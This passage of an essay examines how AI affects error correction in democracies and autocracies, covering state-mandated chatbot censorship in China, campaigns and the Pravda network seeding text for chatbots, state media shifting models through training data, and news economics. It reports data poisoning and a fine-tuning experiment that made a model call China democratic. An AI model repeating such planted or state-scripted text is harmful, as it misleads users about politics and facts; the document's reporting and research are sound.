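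Regulation can go much further, as in China, where AI-generated content must reflect "socialist core values". According to Ball and Hackemann, the regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a process in which the state sets political limits and private companies translate them into rules for their products. Foreign researchers can easily see the results by asking a Chinese chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but Chinese newspapers cannot freely report the researchers' findings.

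### Political campaigns

Campaigns can't control AI companies, so they try to change the sources chatbots draw on. An adviser quoted in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) said chatbots run ordinary web searches and combine the results into a single story. A campaign therefore has to appear in those results and supply text that fits the story it wants. The adviser found chatbots "surprisingly willing" to recommend candidates.

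Allies of both American parties are working to influence what language models say about candidates. Xinhua reported that the left-wing group Run for Something offers CampSight, a service that tracks what the models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite most. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already seen election details in an AI search summary. Carragher found that AI systems' citations are more concentrated than readers' visits, so campaigns may have fewer pages to influence than before.

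Much of this work is harmless or even helpful. California's 2026 ballot for governor had 61 candidates, and clear policy pages from a little-known candidate help chatbots describe that candidate correctly. But officials can also publish pages to bury a failure, which makes it harder to correct. A mayor might publish twenty pages praising the city's water, and a chatbot that found them alongside one newspaper article about lead in the water might present the lead as a minor dispute. A challenger in a close race would publish pages too, but in a small town where the mayor has no serious opponent, there might be no one to publish a response.

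Consultants advertise the practice, so journalists did not have to uncover it. But a voter who reads a chatbot's answer cannot tell which of its sources a campaign wrote to influence chatbots. There is little evidence so far that the practice works. Most strategists who spoke to NOTUS, a political news site, were indifferent to it. A few said that their early efforts had had some success, and some suspected that other organisations were quietly doing the same.

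### Foreign networks and state media

Foreign governments can also publish text for AI systems to absorb. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visited the sites, so the group suspected that the articles were meant for AI models.

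In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. However, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study led by Maxim Alyukov that year, found that only 5 percent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. Most of these references came in answers to narrow questions about which established outlets had published little.

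The two results can be reconciled. NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts imitated people who wanted to spread them. Its figure therefore measures how chatbots perform on the network's best material, not how often ordinary users encounter it. Alyukov's explanation suggests that a chatbot is unlikely to rely on a Pravda site for a subject that hundreds of newspapers have covered, but might do so for one with little coverage, such as the water supply of a town with no newspaper.

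State media can also influence AI systems without aiming at them. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies. Across countries, language models were more favourable to governments when asked in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is only a correlation, so the researchers examined China more closely. They found that the data used to train models included articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they gave an openly available model extra training on such articles, it became more positive about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models were also more positive when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

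The extra training is the strongest part of the evidence because the researchers controlled the training text. It doesn't show how much state media changes a commercial model when mixed with the rest of its training data. The finding is also more worrying for people who ask questions in Chinese than for English-speaking voters, whose language has a much freer press.

This influence took far longer to discover than Grok's outbursts. The researchers ran their audits in 2023 and 2024 and published them in Nature in May 2026, by which time companies had replaced the models. Messing, one of the researchers, has since given newer models the first half of phrases from state media, and they completed the phrases much more often than the older models had. This may be partly because newer models memorize more of all their training text, and memorizing a slogan does not mean a model will endorse it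 in its answers.

### What outside audits can find

Auditors who test a chatbot from outside may have to ask the same question many times. Suppose it slants its answer to a question about the water one time in a hundred, at random. An auditor who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one slanted answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who asks 300 times has a 95 percent chance. But if the chatbot slants its answers only for people who live in the city, an auditor elsewhere might never see a slanted answer, however many times they ask.

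Most audits so far have looked for political leanings. In May 2025, according to The New Republic, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate chatbots' answers to political questions. The raters, including Democrats, thought nearly every major model leaned left. They placed xAI's models second furthest to the left among those of eight companies, so Musk's interventions before the changes of July 2025 had evidently not given Grok a right-wing reputation. The Washington Post got similar results in June 2026, except that Google's Gemini usually presented both sides.

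An answer that seems left-wing may still be accurate. To test for error correction, auditors would need to ask about similar failures by governments of both parties and check whether chatbots report them equally well. NewsGuard's regular tests come closer to this because they measure accuracy. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in reply to 35 percent of NewsGuard's news prompts in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Because the tests use claims that NewsGuard already knows to be false, they can't show whether chatbots leave out true stories.

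From July 2024 until the US presidential election that November, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 questions about the election almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers. They found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. But Fortune (2025) reported the conclusions in October 2025, eleven months after the election.

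## Is AI reducing the amount of original reporting?

If no reporter finds a story, people may never learn of it from a chatbot, even if nobody pressures the AI company to hide it. If the city's newspaper had closed before the doctor tested the children's blood, even an excellent chatbot might have had nothing to tell parents about their water except what the water department itself had published.

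It costs far less to repeat a news story's findings than to report them. Suppose the newspaper spends $30,000 on the story, because a reporter needs three months to get the department's records and a laboratory has to test more taps. Once the story is out, anyone can repeat its central fact, since copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts. Economists call such information a public good. Residents who never read the newspaper also get clean water, but the newspaper has to recover its $30,000 through advertising and subscriptions. A parent who searches online to check whether the water is safe may now read at the top of the results that a doctor has found lead, and stop there, in which case the newspaper earns nothing from that parent.

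### How lost visits can reduce reporting

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, modelled what happens when many readers do this. In the model, news producers earn money only from the time people spend on their sites. The share of people's time with news that goes to AI systems or other intermediaries instead is λ. If all news is true, producers create

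new information = [(1 − λ) × *v* / *c*]ᵏ

in each period, where *v* is the value of new information to readers and *c* is the cost of producing it. The exponent *k* is positive and depends on how fast costs rise with output and how much more time readers spend when there is more news. Old information meanwhile goes out of date, as last year's water tests do, so a society that stops reporting gradually knows less.

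When λ rises, producers earn less and report less. At first the shortage slows the decline, because each new report is worth more when there are fewer of them. But if the stock of information shrinks far enough, reporting itself becomes harder, because a reporter who has never seen a normal water budget, for example, will not notice an unusual one.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose illustrative numbers to draw their graphs. With those numbers, the long-run stock of information changes as follows.

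| Share of time that goes to intermediaries (λ) | Long-run stock of information |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100 |
| 40% | 81 |
| 50% | 57 |
| 51% | 0 |

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the threshold near one half is not a forecast. But the example shows how a gradual decline could turn into a collapse. In the model, a collapse can also outlast its cause, because producers who know almost nothing cannot easily start again when readers return.

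In the model, AI also benefits people by giving them better access to existing information, and it can lower the cost of reporting. With the same illustrative numbers, a 25 percent cut in costs would fully offset a rise in λ from 20 to 40 percent. People might therefore end up better or worse informed, or better informed at first and worse informed later as the reports that AI draws on become scarcer.

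More accurate AI could make the problem worse because, as Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out, chatbots' errors currently give people a reason to check the original source. They also suggest that a single dominant AI company would want to leave newspapers enough readers to survive, since it would continue to need their reporting, while competing companies might each take as many readers as they could. Having many AI companies makes it harder for a government to control the news, but it could also make reporting harder to pay for.

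The model predicts a worse outcome when producers can also publish falsehoods. In an illustrative case where 60 percent of readers can recognise a false report, and a false report costs 40 percent as much as a true one, publishing falsehoods is unprofitable. If AI lowers that cost to 25 percent, three quarters of new reports in the model are false. The jump is so sudden partly because the model's producers have no subscribers and no reputation to lose. Real newspapers have both, and readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* became less likely to cancel their subscriptions after a quiz showed them how good fakes had become.

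*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) finds that AI can make costly reporting unsustainable even if every article is true and every AI answer is accurate. Visits to websites also help search engines identify good sources. If people stop visiting, ordinary search gets worse, which gives them another reason to use AI.

### How many clicks AI summaries take

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result 8 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1 percent of the time. They stopped browsing altogether 26 percent of the time when there was a summary, compared with 16 percent when there wasn't.

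Some of this difference would exist without the summaries, because Google does not add them at random. They appeared for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word, but for 8 percent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a newspaper's name intends to visit its site, but a person asking how many ounces are in a pound may not have clicked on anything even without a summary. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees AI in their results. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), a paper about websites' right to opt out of Google's summaries, cites an experiment that found that AI in search reduces visits to publishers without improving users' experience.

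Google replies that the summaries make searching easier, so people search more and follow more links. Google News offers some precedent. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites research showing that Spanish publishers lost visitors when the service was unavailable in Spain. But Google News mainly offered headlines and short extracts, so readers had to click to get the story, while an AI summary often gives them all they wanted.

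Only 18 percent of searches in March 2025 produced a summary. Even if the summaries caused the whole difference that Pew found, they would have reduced total clicks by a modest 7 percent, from 15 to about 13.9 per 100 searches.

A longer data series leads to a similar estimate. According to The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026), the share of Google searches that ended without a click to any website rose from 49 percent in 2019 to 60 percent in 2024 and 68 percent in early 2026. Most of the rise came before Google introduced AI summaries in May 2024, as Google answered more questions on its own page in other ways. If the earlier trend had continued, the share would have reached about 65 percent by early 2026. On that assumption, AI reduced clicks from about 35 to 32 per 100 searches, or by about 9 percent. Both estimates are rough and cover all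 websites, of which news sites are a small part.

### What publishers have lost

Publishers' own losses are much larger than that. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google searches sent 40 percent fewer readers to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than in July 2025, according to the analytics company Chartbeat. The decline was twice as steep as in the previous year. A 20 percent loss followed by a 40 percent loss would leave publishers with 48 of every 100 visits they originally got from Google.

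AI may take more clicks from news sites than from other sites, and its summaries may have become more complete since Pew's study. People may also be asking chatbots questions they once typed into Google. Chatbots have not sent enough readers to news sites to make up for this. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy*, reports that visits from AI tools remain small compared with visits from search. But Google also changes how it ranks pages, and interest in the news rises and falls, so we cannot attribute the whole 40 percent to AI.

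A 40 percent loss of search visits is also much less than a 40 percent loss of readers. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that search now accounts for 12 percent of those publishers' page views. If search brings in 12 of every 100 views after a 40 percent fall, it previously brought in 20 of every 108. Total views would have fallen by about 7 percent if nothing else changed.

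Even a 7 percent loss of income can force a newspaper to dismiss a larger share of its reporters, because most of its other costs stay the same. For example, a newspaper with an income of $2 million might spend $1.2 million on printing, offices and sales and the remaining $800,000 on ten reporters. If its income fell by 7 percent, or $140,000, and it could not cut its other costs, it would have to dismiss nearly two of the ten. Small publishers also depend more heavily on search. *A 2026 study of search behavior* (Kalau, 2026) reports that they lost 60 percent of their referral traffic in two years.

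Some widely quoted figures exaggerate AI's effect. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that American visits to top news sites fell 30 percent, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But many more people than usual were reading the news in November 2024 because of the presidential election. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by "as much as 89%", but this is a worst case from a company that wants the regulator to act.

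Some readers had left before AI summaries existed. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that before May 2024 publishers were mainly losing direct visitors, while visits from search were fairly stable. Both have declined since then, but Google also made a major change to its rankings in August 2024, which makes it harder to isolate AI's effect on the later decline.

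### Newspapers were closing before AI

The number of newspapers is a better guide than clicks to how much reporting a place gets. Northwestern University's Medill School counts them every year. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 238 American counties now have no local source of news, 26 more than a year earlier, the largest increase in at least five years. It also reports 170 newspaper closures between July 2025 and August 2026, up from 136 in the previous count (Fortune, 2025). The new figure covers more than a year, so the rate of closures rose less than the totals did.

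About 5,400 newspapers remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004. That is an average net loss of about 160 a year over 22 years, and ChatGPT did not exist for most of that period. The latest losses are severe but close to that average.

The immediate causes were also mostly older than AI. Newsprint prices rose by nearly 18 percent in a year, print advertising kept shrinking, and some owners retired without finding a buyer. Many of the newspapers that closed were small weeklies, which tend to rely more on print than on visits from Google. AI may have contributed by slowing the growth of digital income that might have replaced some of the lost print advertising. Entrepreneurs have started about 300 outlets in five years, including 75 in the last year, but too few to replace what has been lost.

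Researchers can't yet estimate how many closures or lost reporting jobs AI has caused, though they can measure how AI summaries affect clicks. Economists measured Craigslist's effect on newspapers by comparing cities it had reached with cities it had not. Google introduced its summaries everywhere in the United States at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group of cities without them to use for comparison.

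McClatchy, which owns 29 American daily newspapers, shows how hard it is to separate the causes of newsroom cuts. In September 2026 it laid off more than 90 journalists at newspapers including the *Miami Herald* and *The Kansas City Star*. Keierleber (2026), in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, reports that the company had lost 39 percent of its visitors and 17 percent of its paid digital subscriptions in a year. But a person close to its executives said the layoffs were not about AI, and the company has heavy debts and a hedge fund owner that had been cutting costs since 2020.

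AI also changed what McClatchy thought worth producing. In November, executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business. They presented new websites that include AI-generated articles and cover crime, college sports, the outdoors and the coastal South. In the model's terms, AI had lowered the cost of articles that need no reporting, which made reporting look expensive by comparison.

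### Licences, courts and regulators

Some AI companies pay for news. In May 2025 *The New York Times* agreed to license its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, close to 1 percent of the *Times*'s revenue. Small newspapers have much less bargaining power, because the amount an AI company will pay depends on how much a publisher's work improves its product, and few users would notice if a chatbot lost access to one local weekly. Licensing therefore gives the most help to publishers that were already the most secure.

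The courts have given publishers only limited help. In February 2025 an American judge ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In June another judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Both cases concerned copying to build a system, whereas a summary of today's news mostly takes facts, which copyright does not protect. By October 2026 publishers' cases against Google over its AI summaries had stalled, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

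Competition law may suit the problem better, because it deals with bargaining power and doesn't depend on anyone owning facts. In October 2025 Britain's competition regulator gave Google a special status in search that lets the regulator impose rules on the company. That December the European Commission began investigating whether Google uses publishers' work for AI answers without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. Google has since tested payments and licences.

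Publishers can now also opt out of the summaries, but they may not, as the title of *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* suggests. A newspaper that opts out alone may gain little. If three other sites have repeated its discovery about the water, Google can summarise them instead, and the newspaper loses even the link. It would gain more if every site that carried the story also opted out.

### AI as a reporter's tool

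AI has helped reporters find things they would otherwise have missed. For *Missing in Chicago*, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024, two non-profit newsrooms used machine learning to search thousands of police misconduct records. The search found complaints about how officers had handled missing-person cases, complaints that the official categories had hidden. *The New York Times* trained a program to look for the craters of 2,000-pound bombs in satellite images of southern Gaza, in areas where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. Reporters then checked its results.

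In both investigations AI reduced the work of searching, which is the benefit the model includes, but it saved much less of the other work. People still had to obtain the police records and talk to the families. A reporter may spend months getting a water department to hand over accounts that AI can read in seconds.

The audit cited by Suzgun and colleagues found AI writing in about 9 percent of new American newspaper articles, but it did not examine who gathered the facts. A reporter who attends a council meeting and has AI turn the notes into an article has still done original reporting, and might use the time saved to cover another meeting, whereas a newspaper that has AI rewrite the council's press release has done none. Readers cannot tell these apart when newspapers do not disclose their use of AI, so they may wrongly think that someone is watching the council.

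### Which reporting is most exposed

Articles that answer common questions, such as how to register to vote or when a match starts, are the most likely to lose readers to AI, because people find them through search and a short summary can replace them completely. Losing these articles would do little direct harm to error correction, but they have helped pay for reporting that does matter for it, much as classified advertisements did before Craigslist.

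A new investigation is less exposed to AI on the day it appears, because people can't ask about a scandal they haven't heard of and AI has nothing to summarise until someone publishes. An exclusive story can still bring in many readers. Culpepper (2026), in *Traffic is declining for local newspapers*, reports that *The Cornell Daily Sun*, a student newspaper, gained about a million visits in September 2026, almost a 500 percent increase, after breaking the story of a lawsuit. Over the same period, most of the leading local newspaper sites had fewer visits than a year earlier.

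But that advantage does not last long, and it comes only after the newspaper has paid for the work. Many investigations find nothing, so income from the successful ones has to cover the cost of the failures. National newspapers with millions of subscribers and non-profit newsrooms with generous donors can afford this. AI most threatens investigative work at local newspapers that have neither and were in trouble before AI arrived.

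Those newspapers also do the routine work that often leads to investigations. A reporter who attends every council meeting may be the first to hear residents complain about brown water, long before a national newspaper would be interested. In southern Illinois, where five neighbouring counties have essentially no local journalism, the regional newspaper has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, said of the outlying counties that "no one's getting there routinely".

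## Does AI weaken or strengthen the ability of autocracies to find their own mistakes?

Because the correction advantage is a difference, it depends as much on what AI does to autocracies as on what it does to democracies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that democracies catch and correct 60 percent of their serious mistakes and autocracies 30 percent, and that developing advanced AI safely requires catching and correcting at least 50 percent.

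| Effect of AI | Democracies | Autocracies | Correction advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Harms both | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Harms democracies and helps autocracies | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
| Harms both, but autocracies more | 50% | 15% | 35 points |

Democracies could keep a lead of 45 to 25 percent over autocracies and still fall short of what safety requires. They could also lose that lead if AI helped autocracies while harming democracies. But if AI harmed autocracies more, the lead could grow even as democracies got worse at correcting mistakes.

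### Why rulers hear too little bad news

Autocrats have trouble learning about mistakes because the people who know about them are afraid to speak. Political scientists call this problem the dictator's dilemma. The economist Ronald Wintrobe, who described it in 1998, thought that this self-censorship deprives a dictator of information he needs to govern and to stay in power (Gehlbach and Luo 2022, *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*).

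Fear can make a serious problem look smaller than a less serious one. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people in a harshly policed province are angry about their water, but 95 percent of them say nothing. In a less harshly policed province, only 200 of every 1,000 are angry, and 80 percent of them say nothing. Officials in the capital then receive 30 complaints per 1,000 people from the first province and 40 from the second, so they send engineers to the second, where fewer people are angry.

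Officials hide bad news too, because their careers depend on good results. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares the economic growth that governments reported with satellite records of light at night, which increases with economic activity and is hard to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so an autocracy that grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent.

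This does not prove that the rulers are misinformed, since they may be the ones falsifying the figures. *Juking the Stats*, an article on Chinese statistics, distinguishes two motives for falsification. National leaders may falsify figures in a crisis to hide how bad things are from the public and prevent a revolt. But leaders also use growth figures to judge lower officials, which gives those officials a reason to inflate them, and this misleads the leaders as well as the public.

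Punishing accurate reports makes the problem worse. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of Martinez's research, notes that the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory. The executions gave the officials running the next census a strong reason to overstate the population.

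To remedy this, rulers can run secret opinion polls or let people send petitions. Gehlbach and Luo argue that a dictator who can fine-tune punishments to control how much people censor themselves escapes the dilemma entirely. A later article, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), finds that the dilemma returns when repression is so heavy that neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular the ruler is. But these models are about discontent, and a ruler might know exactly how many people are angry without knowing that a water department is poisoning children who have no symptoms yet.

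### What AI could tell a ruler

AI might give rulers much of the knowledge that a free press would have supplied, as Harari suggested in 2018. Its greatest advantage would be bypassing officials who hide bad news. If a report of lead in the water must pass through a town, a county, a city and a province, and officials at each level pass on bad news 70 percent of the time, it reaches the capital only 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). An AI system that read the water department's measurements directly, or every complaint to a government hotline, would skip most of those steps.

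China is building systems that could do this. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes drones over Chinese cities and AI-led police operations. The Communist Party can now combine data from whole provinces and expects to set up a national command centre soon. According to Weber, the Party wants to replace a corrupt, expensive surveillance system that depends on human labour with one in which AI does most of the work.

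Satellite images offer rulers another way around dishonest officials. Martinez used them to check governments' figures from outside, and a ruler could check a governor's figures the same way. AI greatly reduces the work of searching the images for failed crops or for factories that were reported but never built.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace predict that AI will reinforce autocrats' errors. They compare governments to systems that act, observe the results and adjust. Democracies get feedback from elections, newspapers and protests as well as from data, so citizens who think an algorithm treats them unfairly can say so in public. In an autocracy, algorithms may reproduce officials' prejudices, with nobody free to point them out. For example, if police train an AI system on records of past arrests to find dissidents, it will send them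 back to the groups they already distrust, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions.

Their best example is China's internet system for reporting diseases, built after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Officials did not use it when a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019. Instead, the local authorities punished the doctor who first reported the illness and repeatedly announced that there were no new cases until important political meetings were over. A faster computer in Beijing would not have helped, because the people who were supposed to enter the cases had reasons not to.

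Officials can also change the facts to suit the measurement. China's president, Xi Jinping, presented a campaign against rural poverty as a success for big data and AI. He later acknowledged that some officials had pushed villagers out of their homes and into city apartments to improve the statistics, and some of those villagers became poor again.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, admits that the essay's boldest statements were "plausibility claims". The essay appeared in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and was mainly about systems that rank posts and make predictions. AI that can read a county's accounts and detect figures that don't match would be harder for officials to fool.

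The two views are probably right about different mistakes. AI should help a ruler most with things a machine can measure without anyone's cooperation, such as the size of a harvest or the smoke from a power station. It should help least when finding a mistake depends on someone reporting it. A sensor could detect lead in the water if the government had thought to install one, but in the city from the earlier examples it was a doctor who suspected the tap water.

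### What AI learns from people who are afraid to speak

A ruler can learn much of what he wants to know from what people write, but censorship changes their writing. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that more repression leaves less useful information in the data, so AI trained on that data works worse.

Farrell describes how Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Yang scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. Censorship AI trained on such posts was poor at recognising dissent, because people had learned not to express it. Adding many more censored posts hardly helped, but accuracy improved significantly when the training data included Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely.

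Foreign posts solve only part of the problem. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) explains that people in China avoid censors with puns, euphemisms and words that sound alike, which Chinese speakers abroad may not use. Companies therefore still employ human censors to judge doubtful cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly so that the state cannot learn coded language from their posts.

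Yang measured how well AI censors posts, not how well it informs a ruler, and the two can conflict. When a censor misses a complaint about the water, other residents can read it and learn that they share the problem. Still, an AI system trained to recognize anger from the posts of people who hide it would probably underestimate it. In the example of the two provinces, the system could interpret all 70 complaints correctly and still rate the mild province as angrier. Newer language models may do better because they are trained on a much wider range of text, including much uncensored Chinese text from abroad.

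Governments can also make AI less informative on purpose. Chinese law requires companies to register AI services before releasing them to the public, and companies had registered 611 by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each.

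Among Chinese models, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that Pan and Xu checked for accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

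The models' training data could explain some of this, since Chinese text contains less about forbidden subjects. But each model refused about as often in English as in Chinese, or only somewhat less, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the difference between languages. The gap between the models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse. ChatGLM, which refused least, dated from before China's rules took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu stress that none of this proves that the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's university origins might also explain why it refused less.

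Such censorship can block harmless questions. DeepSeek would not give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong. A county engineer who asks about a chemical accident the government has covered up might get no answer either. The government could give its senior officials uncensored models, just as it can show them opinion polls the public never sees. But a doctor or an engineer far below them is often the first to notice a mistake, and would have only the public version.

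### How censored text reaches models in democracies

Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describe two ways that the exchange of text between autocracies and democracies harms democracies. Propaganda and censorship make text from autocracies more uniform, and this text influences AI that companies in democracies build. Text that people in democracies write freely also helps autocracies build better tools of repression, as the Twitter posts did in Yang's experiment.

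Waight and colleagues, whose studies found that Chinese state media influences commercial AI models, searched for state media text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training AI. They found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with articles the state had scripted or curated. That is 1.64 percent of the total, but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from websites the researchers recognised as government or news sites, so an AI company that blocked those sites would still have most of the material.

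After the researchers gave a small open model extra training on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions about China in Chinese more favourably than before almost 80 percent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After extra training on 64,000 articles, it answered that China was a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese but spread to languages with similar writing, such as Japanese, and also to English. The model's original training data contained little Chinese, so large commercial models may be harder to shift.

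State media can have this influence without intending to, unlike the Pravda network, which seems to publish for AI systems. State media is free to read because the government pays for it, while newspapers in democracies increasingly charge readers and block AI companies. For example, if a language has 90 independent articles about a government and 10 from state media, and half of the independent articles go behind paywalls, state media's share of the free articles rises from 10 to 18 percent.

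Some of the damage AI does to public debate in democracies would also hurt autocracies, which limits how much they could gain from it. Farrell thinks autocracies have a hidden dependence on the more accurate information that freer societies produce. If fabricated articles and AI-written comments fill the open internet, a Chinese censorship system loses some of its best training data, and a ruler who wants to know what is happening loses a useful source.

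### Fewer protests, fewer warnings

The best evidence on how an autocracy has used AI concerns protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. According to MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, they combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts. Local police bought significantly more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest. The police later hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

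It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without it could make AI seem to cause protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which the police cannot control. When there are protests elsewhere in China, some weather conditions make a local protest more likely. If AI suppresses unrest, those conditions should lead to less unrest in places that have already bought a lot of AI.

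In China, weather that favoured protest raised unrest less where the police had more AI. In a place with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest than usual raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI than average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. AI bought by other government departments made no significant difference, which suggests that the effect came from police use of AI rather than from having a modern local government. But the police chose where to buy AI, so other differences between places could explain some of the result, and the main estimate passes only a lenient test of statistical significance unless the researchers adjust for population. They also say that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability.

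The design resembles Besley and Burgess's study of India, but the results have opposite implications for error correction. Newspapers in India made governments respond more strongly to floods, whereas facial recognition in China made citizens respond less strongly to conditions that would otherwise have led them to protest. A government can learn from a protest that something is wrong, and the protest also gives it a reason to act. Police can use facial recognition to identify protesters, but not to find out why they protested.

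Debates about which system AI will favour are often about stability, so they can easily lose this distinction. In *Can democracy survive AI?* (2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer expects AI to make both tightly closed and very open societies more fragile at first. He thinks it could later strengthen autocracies and weaken democracies, as the technology improves and a few people control the best models, but that this is avoidable if decentralised, open-source AI prevails instead. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues question the assumption that AI gives autocracies a one-sided benefit.

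Bremmer's forecast could be correct even if autocracies get no better at correcting mistakes. A government that can prevent every protest is very stable, but it can also keep a disastrous policy for much longer. A democracy that votes out its government every four years looks unstable by comparison, but voting out governments may be how it corrects its mistakes.

### Would a ruler who learned of a mistake fix it?

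Autocrats sometimes know about a mistake and still don't correct it. In July 1959, during the Great Leap Forward, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong criticising the campaign that was causing the famine. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign, and millions more people died over the next two years. An AI system could not have given Mao a much clearer warning than Peng's that the policy was failing.

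Mao could not easily change course without admitting that he had been wrong. Democratic leaders dislike admitting mistakes just as much, but voters can replace them with new leaders, who can change the policy and are happy to blame the previous government for the mistake.

An autocrat has good reason to fix a mistake that threatens his power. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100, and an uncorrected mistake has a 10 percent chance of bringing him down. His expected loss from leaving it alone is then 10. If admitting it would mean losing authority he values at 8, he fixes it. But if surveillance cuts the chance of his fall by a quarter, to 7.5 percent, he expects to lose less by leaving the mistake alone than by admitting it. The surveillance that Amodei fears could therefore make a ruler less willing to correct mistakes, even if it also made him better informed.

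AI could help an autocracy detect more mistakes while making its ruler less likely to fix them. An autocracy that detects half of its serious mistakes and fixes 60 percent of those corrects 30 percent overall. If AI raised detection to 75 percent but lowered the share of detected mistakes that the ruler fixed to 40 percent, the autocracy would still correct 30 percent.

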